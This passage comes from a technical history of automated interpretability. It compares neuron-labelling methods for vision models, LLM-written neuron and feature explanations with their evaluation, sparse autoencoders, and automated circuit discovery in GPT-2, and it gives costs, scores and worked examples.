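CLIP-Dissect is very fast, however. On a single graphics processor, it labelled five layers of ResNet-50 in 3 minutes 50 seconds. These layers contain 3,904 neurons, so it is possible to compare this with human inspection, using the assumptions from earlier in this history:

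| Way of describing 3,904 neurons | Time |
|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 3 minutes 50 seconds |
| MILAN | 55 minutes 30 seconds |
| Network Dissection | More than 4 hours |
| Compositional explanations | Well over 14 hours |
| One crowd worker, 30 seconds per neuron | 33 hours |
| A researcher's quick look, 5 minutes per neuron | 325 hours |
| The circuits group's average pace | 2,600 to 13,000 hours |

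CLIP-Dissect is about 5,000 times as fast as the quick look, but it produces a word for each neuron, whereas the circuits group also compared each neuron with the layers before and after it. The running time also excludes checking the labels. At one minute per label, a person would need 65 hours to check them all, roughly a thousand times as long as CLIP-Dissect takes to produce them.

The software gives each label a similarity score, which can help people decide which labels to check. Evaluators gave labels above a chosen cut-off 75% of the possible marks, and those below it 53%. About 22% of the neurons in ResNet-50 fell below the cut-off. Checking only those would save most of the work but miss many of the wrong labels, because labels above the cut-off also lost about a quarter of the marks.

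The labels also help a little with the second job, explaining weights. In ResNet-50's final layer, neurons connected by larger weights tended to have labels with more similar meanings. The correlation was only 0.12 across all two million weights and 0.26 across the largest 50,000, so labels predict individual weights poorly.

### Whole phrases, test images and searchable neurons

A single word is often not enough to describe a hidden neuron. Describe-and-Dissect, proposed by Bai and colleagues in 2024, produces phrases without training a new model. It collects the images that activate a neuron most, along with crops of the most active regions. BLIP, a captioning model, describes each image, and the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo then generates five candidate labels that summarise what the captions have in common.

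The method then uses an image generator, Stable Diffusion, to draw ten pictures of each candidate, and measures how strongly they activate the neuron. It chooses a label based on these activations and on how much the new pictures resemble the original ones. The new pictures serve much the same purpose as the circuits group's drawings of curves, but nobody has to write a drawing program for each concept.

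Crowd workers gave Describe-and-Dissect's labels for ResNet-50 an average of 4.15 out of 5, compared with 3.67 for CLIP-Dissect and 3.21 for MILAN. They also chose its label as the best of four in 51% of cases. But the workers saw ten images that Bai and colleagues' own method had selected, and the researchers acknowledge that a different selection might have helped the other methods.

It is less clear that Describe-and-Dissect beats CLIP-Dissect on output neurons. On one measure of similarity to the true class name, Describe-and-Dissect scored 0.46 and MILAN 0.28, while Oikarinen and Weng had reported 0.53 for CLIP-Dissect on the same network. Bai and colleagues left CLIP-Dissect out of this comparison because its word list can contain the class names. That is reasonable, but it means their claim to have beaten CLIP-Dissect depends on the workers' ratings.

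One application by Bai and colleagues shows how a fluent label can mislead. In a classifier of satellite images, their method labelled 42% of the neurons in one layer "fishing". Deleting all of these neurons did not change the accuracy for any class, and Bai and colleagues concluded that they were irrelevant to the task. Another possibility is that the neurons hardly respond to satellite images. The test collection also contained ordinary photographs, so "fishing" may describe a few of those rather than anything the classifier uses.

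Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, were less interested in writing better labels than in making a whole network searchable. SemanticLens crops the images that activate a neuron to the relevant parts and passes them through a model such as CLIP. It then represents the neuron by the average of the resulting vectors:

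$$\vartheta_k=\frac{1}{|E_k|}\sum_{x\in E_k}F(x)$$

Here $E_k$ is the set of cropped images for neuron $k$, and $F(x)$ is the vector for an image $x$ in that set. About 30 images per neuron were enough for a stable average on ImageNet. A user can then type a word, turn it into a vector with the same model and find the neurons closest to it. Users can compare the neurons of two networks in the same way.

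SemanticLens also estimates how much each neuron contributed to a particular prediction, which CLIP-Dissect does not. Users can combine these estimates with lists of concepts that the network should and should not rely on. For example, Dreyer and colleagues compared a skin-cancer classifier with the ABCDE rule that doctors use to recognise melanoma. They describe the method as working without human input, although someone with medical knowledge still has to supply the lists. Checking a network against such lists may be a better use of an auditor's time than reading thousands of labels.

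### Labour as a motive

All five methods have some connection to the labour argument, but it was rarely the only motivation. Mu and Andreas cite *Zoom In* among methods that depend on ad hoc manual inspection and say they want to automate explanation, but their main complaint is that single concepts describe neurons too simply. Their paper appeared only three months after *Zoom In*, and their method extends Network Dissection.

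Hernandez and colleagues object that visualizations leave much of the interpretation to people and cannot support large-scale analysis. They cite *Curve Circuits*, another article in the Circuits thread, as evidence that manual inspection finds features, such as orientation and spatial relations, that are missing from fixed lists. So they use the circuits work mainly to show what automatic labels should be able to describe, rather than how much labour manual analysis takes.

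CLIP-Dissect and Describe-and-Dissect make the most direct link to InceptionV1 circuit work. Both cite *Zoom In* among manual studies that give high-quality explanations but take a lot of labour. Oikarinen and Weng also object to a different kind of labour, labelling pixels for Network Dissection. Dreyer and colleagues argue more generally that having to investigate components by hand prevents researchers from studying large modern networks.

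These researchers wanted automatic descriptions because analysing neurons by hand is laborious, but most of their design choices were meant to fix faults in earlier automatic methods, such as Broden's limited vocabulary and MILAN's need for training data. David Bau, who led the work on Network Dissection, also worked on MILAN.

### What happens to polysemantic neurons

Compositional explanations can join several meanings with OR. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 randomly chosen neurons along with their formulas and judged 31% to be polysemantic. Of the other 88 neurons, 28 had formulas made of seemingly unrelated words, but their images shared a visual property, as in the vertical rails example. A person had to look at the images to tell these neurons from polysemantic ones.

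MILAN can also name more than one thing, because its annotators were told that the highlighted regions might show several, but it doesn't do so reliably. It missed the cupcakes when describing a neuron that responded to dog faces and cupcakes. Deleting neurons whose descriptions contained very different words harmed a ResNet-18's accuracy much less than deleting neurons at random. If this holds in other networks, people could analyse many polysemantic neurons last, although their rare meanings might still matter.

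CLIP-Dissect normally gives one label per neuron, and its similarity score favours a concept that fits all the images that activate the neuron most strongly. Oikarinen and Weng tried pairs of words, but acknowledge that their method and most others cannot fully describe a neuron with complicated behaviour. An extended version of Describe-and-Dissect can return several labels. The standard version instructs GPT-3.5 to write a label that covers most of the similarities between the captions, "not necessarily all", so the label can easily omit a less common meaning.

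SemanticLens averages the vectors of a neuron's images, which is a problem when the neuron has several unrelated meanings. If the images split equally between two meanings whose vectors are at right angles, the average has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 to each. With five such meanings the similarity falls to 0.45, and a search for any one of them might not find the neuron. Dreyer and colleagues also provide a measure of how polysemantic a neuron is, which users could check to see whether the average is unreliable.

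### Testing whether a description is right

Most of the ratings so far come from people who looked at the images that activate a neuron most. *CoSy* (Kopf et al., 2024) proposed a test that needs no raters. An image generator makes pictures from the description, and software checks whether they activate the neuron more than ordinary photographs do, as they should if the description is right. *LINE* (2026), which presents a newer labelling method, explains that the images are generated because it is hard to find natural collections that isolate any concept a description might mention.

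CoSy uses two scores. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a random generated picture activates the neuron more than a random control photograph, with ties counting as half. The other, mean activation difference, compares the average activations of the two groups. Both depend on the image generator. If it always draws zebras on grass, a neuron that detects grass could score well on the description "zebra".

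The scores have another weakness even with perfect pictures. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, a 2025 paper led by Oikarinen, puts 19 existing ways of evaluating descriptions into one framework and applies two sanity tests. The Missing Labels Test removes some of a concept's correct labels, and the Extra Labels Test adds incorrect ones. A useful score should fall in both cases. Common measures that fail at least one test include AUC, mean activation difference, and recall, which is computed only from images that activate the neuron strongly.

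An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose a collection has 1,000 images, of which 200 show animals, 20 of those show dogs and ten of the dogs are poodles. A neuron fires equally strongly for every dog and never for anything else. Recall here is the share of the activating images that fit the description:

| Description | Recall | AUC | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
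| "poodle" | 50% | 0.995 | 0.50 |
| "animal" | 100% | 0.55 | 0.10 |

Recall is the same for "dog" and "animal", because both descriptions fit every image that activates the neuron. AUC is almost the same for "dog" and "poodle", because the ten images of other dogs are far outnumbered by the 980 images without dogs. CoSy would also score these two descriptions similarly, since pictures of poodles would activate this neuron as strongly as pictures of dogs in general. IoU is lower for both wrong descriptions in this example, but calculating it requires labels for the whole collection, which open-vocabulary methods were meant to avoid.

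This also affects the human ratings of CLIP-Dissect and Describe-and-Dissect. Workers who see only the ten strongest images can notice that "poodle" is too narrow, but have no evidence that "animal" is too broad. Adding a few random images does not fix this, and *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* finds that such sampling also fails the checks. In the example, a test on the 20 dogs and 20 random images without dogs would include only about four other animals. The IoU for "animal" would be about 0.84 instead of 0.10, so the wrong description would look nearly right.

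## Language models that describe neurons and features, 2023–2026

Language models have far more neurons than InceptionV1, and people can't guess what one does by looking at a picture. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (May 2023) used GPT-4 to explain every neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older language model with 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-4 also graded its own explanations.

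The idea for this project came from Nick Cammarata, who had sorted more than 800 images by hand to test one curve detector in InceptionV1. He suggested asking GPT-4 to explain neurons and showed that a simple version worked. Reducing labour was one stated motive. In its summary of the same title, OpenAI wrote that people had traditionally inspected neurons manually, which "doesn't scale well" to networks with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. OpenAI also wanted to automate AI alignment research in general, and expected explanations to improve as the models that write them improve.

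### How GPT-4 explains a neuron and grades the explanation

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each neuron has one activation per token. According to *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), the method finds its examples by running GPT-2 XL over 50,000 text excerpts and keeping the 20 that activate a neuron most.

GPT-4 then reads these excerpts as a list of tokens, each followed by its activation on a scale from 0 to 10, and writes a short explanation. Next, GPT-4 acts as a simulator. It sees the explanation and a text but not the activations, and has to predict them. For each token it assigns a probability to every whole number from 0 to 10, and the prediction is the average of those numbers weighted by their probabilities. The score is the correlation between the real activations $a_t$ and the simulated ones $s_t$:

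$$\rho=\frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(s_t-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2\,\sum_t (s_t-\bar s)^2}}$$

Here $\bar a$ and $\bar s$ are the averages over all tokens. The following invented example has five tokens and three candidate explanations:

| Token | Real activation | Simulated from "days of the week" | Simulated from "days and times of day" | Simulated from "verbs" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
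| met | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| on | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 9 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| morning | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| **Score** | | **0.85** | **0.99** | **−0.43** |

"Days of the week" gets a good score although it misses the neuron's response to "morning", because the strongest activation dominates the sum. The score also doesn't depend on the scale of the predictions. If the simulator had predicted 5 for "Tuesday" instead of 10, and 0 for the rest, "days of the week" would still score 0.85.

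A real score uses more text, typically five excerpts that contain the neuron's strongest activations and five random ones. Random excerpts alone would be a poor test, because most neurons fire rarely and the sample might contain no activations.

Bills and colleagues also used a more demanding test, which Atkinson and Feucht call the gold standard. It replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones while GPT-2 XL runs, and measures how much the model's predictions change. A score of 1 means they don't change at all, and 0 means the simulation does no better than giving the neuron its average activation everywhere. This test took a lot of computation, so the researchers mostly relied on the correlation, which they found was a reasonable substitute.

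### Most explanations scored poorly

GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons of the kind the project studied, about 30 times as many as InceptionV1. Their explanations scored only 0.151 on average. *Exploring Llama 3 8B MLP Neurons* reports that 5,203 explanations, or 1.7%, scored above 0.7. More than 1,000 scored at least 0.8, which OpenAI took to mean that the explanation accounted for most of the neuron's strongest activity. Most of these well-explained neurons were not very interesting, and GPT-4 explained many of the interesting neurons poorly.

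Scores tended to fall in later layers, and they fell sharply for larger models. This is a problem for the labour argument, since larger models are the reason for automating. But scores rose when a more capable model wrote the explanations, and when GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples and revised its explanation after seeing how the neuron responded to them.

OpenAI also paid contractors to write and evaluate explanations. In 2023, GPT-4's explanations were cheaper than the contractors' but less accurate, although people did prefer the explanations that scored higher.

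OpenAI acknowledged the method's limitations. A short explanation may not fit a polysemantic neuron, or one that detects something people have no word for. The explanations also describe only the text that activates a neuron, not the neuron's effect on the rest of the model. For example, a neuron that fires at full stops could help the model write a capital letter next, or help it count sentences. Because the method finds correlations without explaining the mechanism behind them, even a high-scoring explanation could fail on unfamiliar kinds of text. Of the jobs done by hand on InceptionV1, the method automated the first and a limited version of the third, but not the second, explaining the weights.

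In August 2023, OpenAI announced that it had mistakenly run GPT-2 with a slightly different activation function from the original, according to a notice reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The model behaved very similarly, but the activations GPT-4 explained were not exactly those of the original GPT-2.

### Do the best explanations hold up?

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 explanations drawn at random from the about 1,700 that OpenAI's method had scored at 0.8 or higher. Those 1,700 were roughly the top 0.6% of the method's explanations, so the test favoured the method.

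The researchers read each explanation as a claim that the neuron fires for everything that fits the explanation and for nothing else. To test whether it fires for everything that fits, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted the explanation and write a sentence containing each one. They checked these sentences by hand, found more than 95% valid, and removed wrong or ambiguous ones. To test whether it fires for nothing else, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether that text fitted the explanation.

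The neurons fired for only 64% of the cases that fitted their explanations, and only 50% of the cases that made the neurons fire fitted the explanations. The F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of these two figures, was 0.56. Explanations paired with random neurons scored zero, so GPT-4's explanations contained real information. But one neuron that supposedly detected days of the week fired for "Wednesday" in one sentence and not for "Thursday" in another.

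Among these explanations, GPT-4 scores had almost no correlation with F1 (−0.1). However, the explanations all scored between 0.8 and 1, and a relationship would be hard to detect in such a narrow range.

Huang and colleagues also explain how a bad explanation can get a high score. Suppose a neuron fires only for "2000", and the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the claim is wrong, but the five excerpts with the strongest activations all contain "2000". The mistake can show up only if one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand does, the chance is

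$$1-(1-0.001)^5\approx 0.005$$

So the score would miss the error 99.5% of the time. Human ratings of image labels had the same weakness, because a few random pictures could not show that "animal" was too broad a label for a neuron that detects dogs.

This test counts any activation above zero as firing, which makes it stricter in one respect than the claim it examines. OpenAI had claimed only that the explanations covered most of a neuron's strongest activity. A neuron that responds strongly to days of the week and weakly to many other things would do badly on this test even if its label was useful. But finding every neuron that responds to a dangerous topic would require something closer to the stricter standard.

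### Do the explained neurons affect the model's behaviour?

The second test checked whether GPT-2 XL uses the neurons as the explanations suggest. If a neuron represents the year in "The year after 2023 is", replacing its activation with the one it has in "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001. Huang and colleagues tried swaps like this for numbers, verbs, times and places, using tasks such as converting units and naming capital cities. The explanations for these concepts cover about 80,000 neurons.

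They ranked the neurons by how well GPT-4's explanations matched a concept, swapped a growing share of them, and compared the results with those from swapping random neurons. On most tasks, the ranked neurons did about as well as random ones. Only the neurons with explanations about numbers did better. A simpler method, which chose neurons whose activations correlated with the relevant words in the test sentences, did much better on every task.

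These results point to two faults. GPT-4's labels were a poor guide to which neurons mattered, since the simpler method found neurons with larger effects. (The comparison is a little unfair, because the simpler method could use the test sentences.) The researchers also found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour as predicted, a problem that more accurate labels for single neurons would not fix. Even in the first layer, where the effects were most concentrated, the change required swapping hundreds of neurons.

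Huang and colleagues also doubted that ordinary language was precise enough. More than 30% of the explanations contained "related to", and one read "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether a question mark counts. They suggested that a programming language might be better. That would make explanations easier to test, but fewer people could read them.

OpenAI does not seem to have published a reply, but two of the researchers behind its method, William Saunders and Henk Tillman, discussed the tests with Huang and colleagues. OpenAI had already conceded that its explanations described correlations. The disagreement is therefore less about the facts than about what a score of 0.8 justifies. The tests suggest that an explanation with that score can give a researcher a hypothesis, but is not enough to justify editing a model or declaring it safe.

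### Better descriptions of the same neurons

Transluce, a research organisation, tried to make the descriptions more accurate without making them expensive. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe all 458,752 neurons of the same kind in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta. One of their motives is that studying a model's internals by hand takes a lot of labour and limits researchers to a few behaviours. They also cite the audit of OpenAI's explanations as evidence that automatic descriptions were too imprecise.

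Their main improvement was to generate many descriptions of each neuron and keep the best. A version of GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, wrote 25 descriptions per neuron from varying sets of examples, and a simulator then scored them on other text. For one neuron, five sample descriptions scored between 0.01 and 0.86. The best identified word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", while a weak one mentioned "specific terms related to technical information". The first few extra descriptions helped most.

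Scoring this many descriptions with a large model would have cost too much, so Choi and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict activations directly. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the best descriptions from earlier rounds so it would need fewer attempts. Neurons in Llama can have positive or negative activations, and they described the two directions separately. One neuron, for instance, responded positively to mentions of the east or west coast and negatively to places in the Pacific Northwest.

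The researchers compared the automatic descriptions with a human expert's descriptions of 100 random neurons. The expert was one of the researchers, chosen for scoring highest among four candidates, and could see the simulator's scores and revise a description before submitting it. The automatic descriptions averaged 0.61, compared with 0.55 for the expert's, and scored higher for 75 of the 100 neurons.

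That reverses the result of 2023, but the comparison favours the software, which had 25 attempts per neuron while the person averaged three. The simulator was also trained on descriptions written by software. With a different simulator that had no such training, the scores were closer, at 0.38 against 0.34. The test therefore supports the claim that software can match an expert at this task, but not that it understands neurons better. The examples also came mostly from the neurons' strongest activations, so both the software and the person could have missed what a neuron does at weaker ones.

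The saving in labour is much clearer. The expert took about 3.6 minutes per neuron and described only one direction of each. Describing both directions of every neuron at that pace would take about 55,000 hours, or 27.5 person-years. The automatic descriptions cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron. At 3.6 minutes each, InceptionV1's 10,000 neurons would take 600 hours. The expert's pace was therefore close to that of the quick look Olah's group gave many neurons, and much faster than that of its study of curves.

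Choi and colleagues say that their method describes what neurons respond to but not how the model reaches its decisions. They also found that some "bible" neurons fired on text unrelated to the Bible. A more careful labeller might notice these other responses, but would need a longer description to cover them. *NeuronScope* (2026) takes that approach, separating the candidate explanations for each neuron into distinct meanings and revising each against the neuron's activations. This describes a polysemantic neuron more accurately, but leaves people with several descriptions to read and no clear idea of which one applies when the neuron fires.

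### When the neuron is the wrong unit

Even a labeller that never makes a mistake can score poorly when a neuron has several unrelated meanings. Suppose a neuron has three such meanings, each of which appears in 1% of tokens, never together, and that it fires equally strongly for each. A perfect description of one meaning would have a correlation of only about 0.57 with the neuron's activations over random text. With five meanings, the correlation drops to 0.44. A complete list of the meanings would score 1, but it would not show what the neuron contributes to any one of them.

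OpenAI's researchers had already found evidence that explanation scores depend on the unit being explained. Atkinson and Feucht describe an experiment in which the researchers started with a random direction, a weighted combination of neurons in one layer. GPT-4 explained the direction and simulated its activations, and software then adjusted the weights to bring the direction closer to the simulation. After repeated rounds, directions in layer 10 had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for neurons in that layer, with GPT-4 as the labeller in both cases. However, the procedure searches for directions that are easy to explain, so a high score does not show that GPT-2 XL uses them.

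Sparse autoencoders look for better units without asking whether a language model can explain them. Such a network takes the activations $x$ of a layer and rebuilds them from a large set of learned directions $d_i$:

$$x\approx b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

The number $f_i(x)$ is how active feature $i$ is, and $b$ is a constant. There are more features than neurons, but only a few may be active at once. One common way to train the autoencoder is to minimise

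$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)$$

where $\hat x$ is the rebuilt version. The first term penalises mistakes in the rebuilding, and the second penalises using features. Another way is to keep only the $k$ most active features and set the rest to zero.

A small example shows why limiting the number of active features helps. Suppose a layer has two neurons. Cats activate the first, leaves activate the second, and cars activate both equally. The first neuron's label therefore has to be "cats and cars". If both neurons have an activation of 5, the picture could contain a car, or a cat with a leaf. An autoencoder with three features can represent this as one active feature, "car", or as two, "cat" and "leaf", and its training favours the single feature. That is usually right if cats and leaves rarely appear together, but wrong for a cat in a tree. Each of the three features has only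 one meaning to label.

This helps with polysemantic neurons, but the new units have their own problems. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists features that never activate, duplicates, features that absorb part of another feature's role or split into narrower ones, and features that change when researchers repeat the training from a different random start. Researchers also have far more to label, because an autoencoder for a large language model can have millions of features, compared with the hundreds of thousands of neurons in the models above.

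### Labelling millions of features

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built open-source software to describe features automatically. They also wanted to save labour, since people could not interpret millions of features one by one. They collected each feature's activations over 10 million tokens of text and showed 40 short examples to Llama 3.1 70B, which wrote the description. They marked the tokens that activated the feature and listed the activation strengths after each example, whereas OpenAI had given a number after every token.

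The choice of examples affected the descriptions, much as it had with the curve detectors. Given only the strongest activations, the model wrote specific descriptions that did not fit weaker activations. Given examples from the whole range, it wrote descriptions that covered more cases but were sometimes too broad to mean much, such as "Various nouns denoting sports, social groups, and objects". Tests that use only the strongest activations would not reveal this trade-off.

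Paulo and colleagues also changed the test. A feature is inactive for almost every token, so they thought a good description should mainly distinguish text that activates it from text that does not. They proposed five new ways to measure this:

- In detection, a language model reads the description and decides which passages activate the feature.
- In fuzzing, the passages have some tokens marked, and the model decides whether the marks are in the right places.
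- Surprisal scoring measures whether the description makes passages that activate the feature easier for a language model to predict.
- Embedding scoring uses a small model to compare the description with each passage, much as a search engine would.
- Intervention scoring changes the feature's activation and measures how well the description fits the text that the model then writes.

Detection and fuzzing catch different mistakes. If a feature fires for "the" only in legal documents, the description "the word 'the'" would do well at fuzzing, because it leads the model to the right tokens. It would do badly at detection, because almost every passage contains "the". Neither test is good at catching a slightly wrong description of something like the neuron that fires for 2000 but not for 2001, because the inactive passages are unlikely to mention 2001. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that the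 choice of inactive examples needs more work.

They compared four of the scores, and OpenAI's simulation score, with human ratings of 81 descriptions. Fuzzing agreed most closely, with a rank correlation of 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59. Surprisal and embedding agreed much less, at 0.34 and 0.32. Descriptions by Llama, by the more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by a person scored about the same.

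Features scored significantly higher than neurons, which supports the view that using neurons as the unit of analysis had been part of the problem. Paulo and colleagues also tried counting only the most active neurons for each token, to make the neurons as sparse as the features. This raised the neurons' scores, but they were still much lower than the features' scores.

Intervention scoring addresses one of the limits that OpenAI had admitted, that its method ignored a neuron's downstream effects. One feature in Google's Gemma 2 9B had a detection score of only 0.6, where guessing would give 0.5. Turning it up made the model start writing words about reputation, so the feature had a simple meaning in terms of the model's output rather than its input. On average, features with low fuzzing scores were slightly easier to explain through their effects.

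### Writing descriptions is cheap, and checking them costs more

The price of descriptions fell quickly, partly because cheaper models could write them. EleutherAI, the research group behind the software, estimated that describing 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would have cost about $200,000 with earlier methods, compared with $1,300 using Llama 3.1. The later paper gives a lower price, $200 per million features, for writing the descriptions alone. Scoring them costs much more. With Llama 3.1 70B and 100 passages per feature, detection costs $5,880 per million features and fuzzing $6,760. A researcher who used both would spend about 98% of the budget on scoring.

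The following figures are not strictly comparable, since they involve different models and different amounts of text:

| Source | What the price includes | Cost per neuron or feature |
|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's estimate for earlier methods | Explaining GPT-2 features | 13 cents |
| Choi and colleagues | Writing 25 descriptions and choosing the best | 4.6 cents |
| Paulo and colleagues | Writing one description | 0.02 cents |
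| Paulo and colleagues | Writing one description, with detection and fuzzing | 1.3 cents |

OpenAI's simulation method costs far more if a researcher uses a commercial model without access to its probabilities. Predicting one token at a time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would cost about $2.19 per feature, or $2.2 million for a million features. Fuzzing is much cheaper and, in this sample, agreed slightly better with people's judgements.

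*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) used the same software on 540 features from a small Llama model. Writing the descriptions cost about $5, and scoring them, still the larger expense, cost about $45. The total was a little over nine cents per feature, much more than the earlier estimate but still very little compared with the cost of an expert.

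Researchers still use human judgement as the standard for checking automatic scores. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) notes that crowd workers' ratings are expensive and noisy, and proposes ways to get more information from fewer ratings. Checking whether the descriptions are true therefore makes up a growing share of the remaining labour.

### Sparse autoencoders on InceptionV1

Researchers have also looked for these new units in InceptionV1, the network where the labour argument began. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, by Liv Gorton, applies sparse autoencoders to the five early layers that Olah's group had catalogued. Gorton wanted to see whether the method could get past the polysemantic neurons that had blocked the original project, rather than to save labour.

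Gorton used artificial curves, as the circuits group had done, to confirm that the additional curve detectors fill gaps between the known ones. Some neurons turned out to be mixtures, such as 3b:359, which responds to curves in two very different directions. The autoencoder split this neuron mainly into three features, two for single curves and one that still responded to both directions. Gorton suspected the third was a mistake, so she trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on active features. The double-curve feature became weaker and the two single-curve features stronger, as expected if she was right.

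Gorton also used the method to interpret a neuron that the circuits group had been unable to place in any family. The autoencoder separated this neuron, number 44 in the second layer, conv2d1, into features for brightness gradients, colour contrasts and certain complex stripe-like patterns. It also split 3b:376, a boundary detector with a preference for fur, into a general boundary detector and one for fur. Gorton chose these examples and does not claim to have measured how often such splits work. She interpreted the features by looking at feature visualizations and photographs, so the autoencoder automated the choice of units but not their description.

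Two of Gorton's autoencoders covered only one branch of their layer, because she expected each feature to stay within the branch whose filter size suited it best. She later found that many features were spread across branches. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated, with up to about 80% of a feature's weight in the 5×5 branch. A method applied to each branch separately will therefore miss some features, and so will a person who studies each neuron separately.

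In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) continued with the next five layers, mixed4a to mixed4e. In most of these layers, the 5×5 branch contributed heavily to animal features. The animal features in mixed4b often concerned pose or position in the picture, while those in mixed4d and mixed4e corresponded more closely to particular species. Colour features in mixed4d relied more on a 1×1 branch.

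Bozoukov gives examples of this pattern but not a full list of features. He concludes that understanding InceptionV1 as a whole still requires more work, and suggests that automated interpretability could do it. He does not claim that only automation could, but given his numbers, it is understandable that he would look for help.

### What the 10,000 neurons do not count

Bozoukov's autoencoders have 16 features for every neuron. The five layers contain 2,896 neurons, according to Szegedy and colleagues' table, so the autoencoders have 46,336 features. Looking at each neuron for five minutes would take about 240 hours, or six weeks of full-time work. Looking at each feature for five minutes would take nearly 3,900 hours, or almost two person-years. Software could describe all the features for about $2,100 if an image feature cost as little to describe as a text feature did in Transluce's project.

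Unlike the number of neurons, which is fixed by the network's design, the total of 46,336 features depends on how finely a researcher divides the network, so it is not an exact count of meaningful things in these layers. Bozoukov chose the factor of 16, while Gorton used factors between two and eight for the earlier layers. Some features never activate. Bozoukov cites a language model autoencoder in which only 12 million of 34 million features were ever active. Others may be duplicates or arbitrary divisions of a broader concept.

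The figure of 10,000 is therefore a sound count of neurons but a poor measure of the work. It can be too low, because one neuron may take part in many features, though each feature should be easier to describe than a polysemantic neuron. Counting features instead of neurons raises $N$ and lowers $c$ in the formula for analysis time, and neither effect is known well enough to give a reliable total. Olah's group understood about 30% of the neurons, but nobody can say what share of the network's features those neurons represent.

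The number of possible connections grows faster than the number of features. Mixed4b and mixed4c have 512 neurons each, so there are 262,144 possible pairs between them. With 16 times as many features in each layer, there would be about 67 million. Most of these pairs probably matter very little, but even an accurate list of labels does not show which ones matter.

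## Automated circuit discovery, 2022–2026

Researchers studying language models first looked for the important connections by hand, as Olah's group had done with InceptionV1, and then wrote software to automate the most time-consuming part of the work.

### A circuit found by hand in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) examined how GPT-2 small, the smallest version of GPT-2, finishes a sentence about one person giving something to another. They call this task indirect object identification. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, and the sentence breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The sensible answer is "Mary", since John is the one giving. GPT-2 small scores the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

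The analysis traced the task through the model's 144 attention heads. Each head copies information from some earlier tokens to the current position. Heads are much larger units than InceptionV1's neurons, so a circuit made of heads has fewer parts, but one head may do several things.

The researchers mainly used a form of activation patching. They ran the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, then replaced one head's output in the first run with its output from the second. To isolate a connection, they passed the replacement only along chosen paths, such as straight to the model's output. If this lowered the probability of "Mary" relative to "John", that connection had carried useful information. They first found the heads that directly affected the output, then the heads that influenced those, and kept working backwards.

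This led them to 26 heads, which they sorted into seven groups. Of the three main groups, the first detects that "John" appears twice, the second uses this to steer attention away from "John", and the third copies the remaining name to the output. Patching alone did not reveal these roles, so the researchers also looked at where each head attends and devised separate tests, such as checking whether the third group copies names in general.

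When Wang and colleagues replaced the other heads' activations with their averages, the circuit kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name. They also tested whether they had missed anything by removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model and comparing the two. The two behaved alike when the heads were chosen at random, but software searching for the worst case found sets whose removal made them differ by as much as 87% of the model's original preference. Finding every relevant head is hard partly because some act as backups. When the researchers removed the three heads that copy the name, other heads compensated and performance dropped by only 5%.

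The study also left gaps that more labour might have filled. Wang and colleagues skipped some checks on two groups of heads for lack of time, and they did not work out what the model's layers of neurons contribute. But they understood the circuit well enough to predict that, because it relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name as well would cause errors. Doing so raised the model's error rate from 0.7% to 23%.

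### ACDC: testing every connection

Arthur Conmy, who had worked on this circuit, then helped to automate the search. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues write that finding circuits "relies on a lot of manual inspection by humans", which they call a major obstacle to studying larger models and more complicated behaviour. Their source is the survey by Räuker and colleagues, which had used the InceptionV1 curve study as an example. The circuits work therefore influenced this method partly through its critics.

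Conmy and colleagues describe three steps that earlier studies followed. Researchers first choose a behaviour, prompts that produce it and a way to measure it. They then decide which units to treat as the parts of the model. Finally, they patch activations repeatedly to remove every part and connection that the behaviour does not need. Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), automates the third step.

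It treats the model as a computational graph whose nodes are the input, the output, the attention heads and the layers of neurons. Each component in GPT-2 adds its result to a running total that all later components take as input, so each component has an edge to every later one. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges, counting a head's three kinds of input separately.

ACDC also needs a corrupted version of each prompt, one that does not call for the behaviour. To remove an edge, it replaces what the edge carries with the value from the corrupted prompt. It then measures how far the model's predictions have moved, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

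$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H)=\sum_y p_G(y)\log\frac{p_G(y)}{p_H(y)}$$

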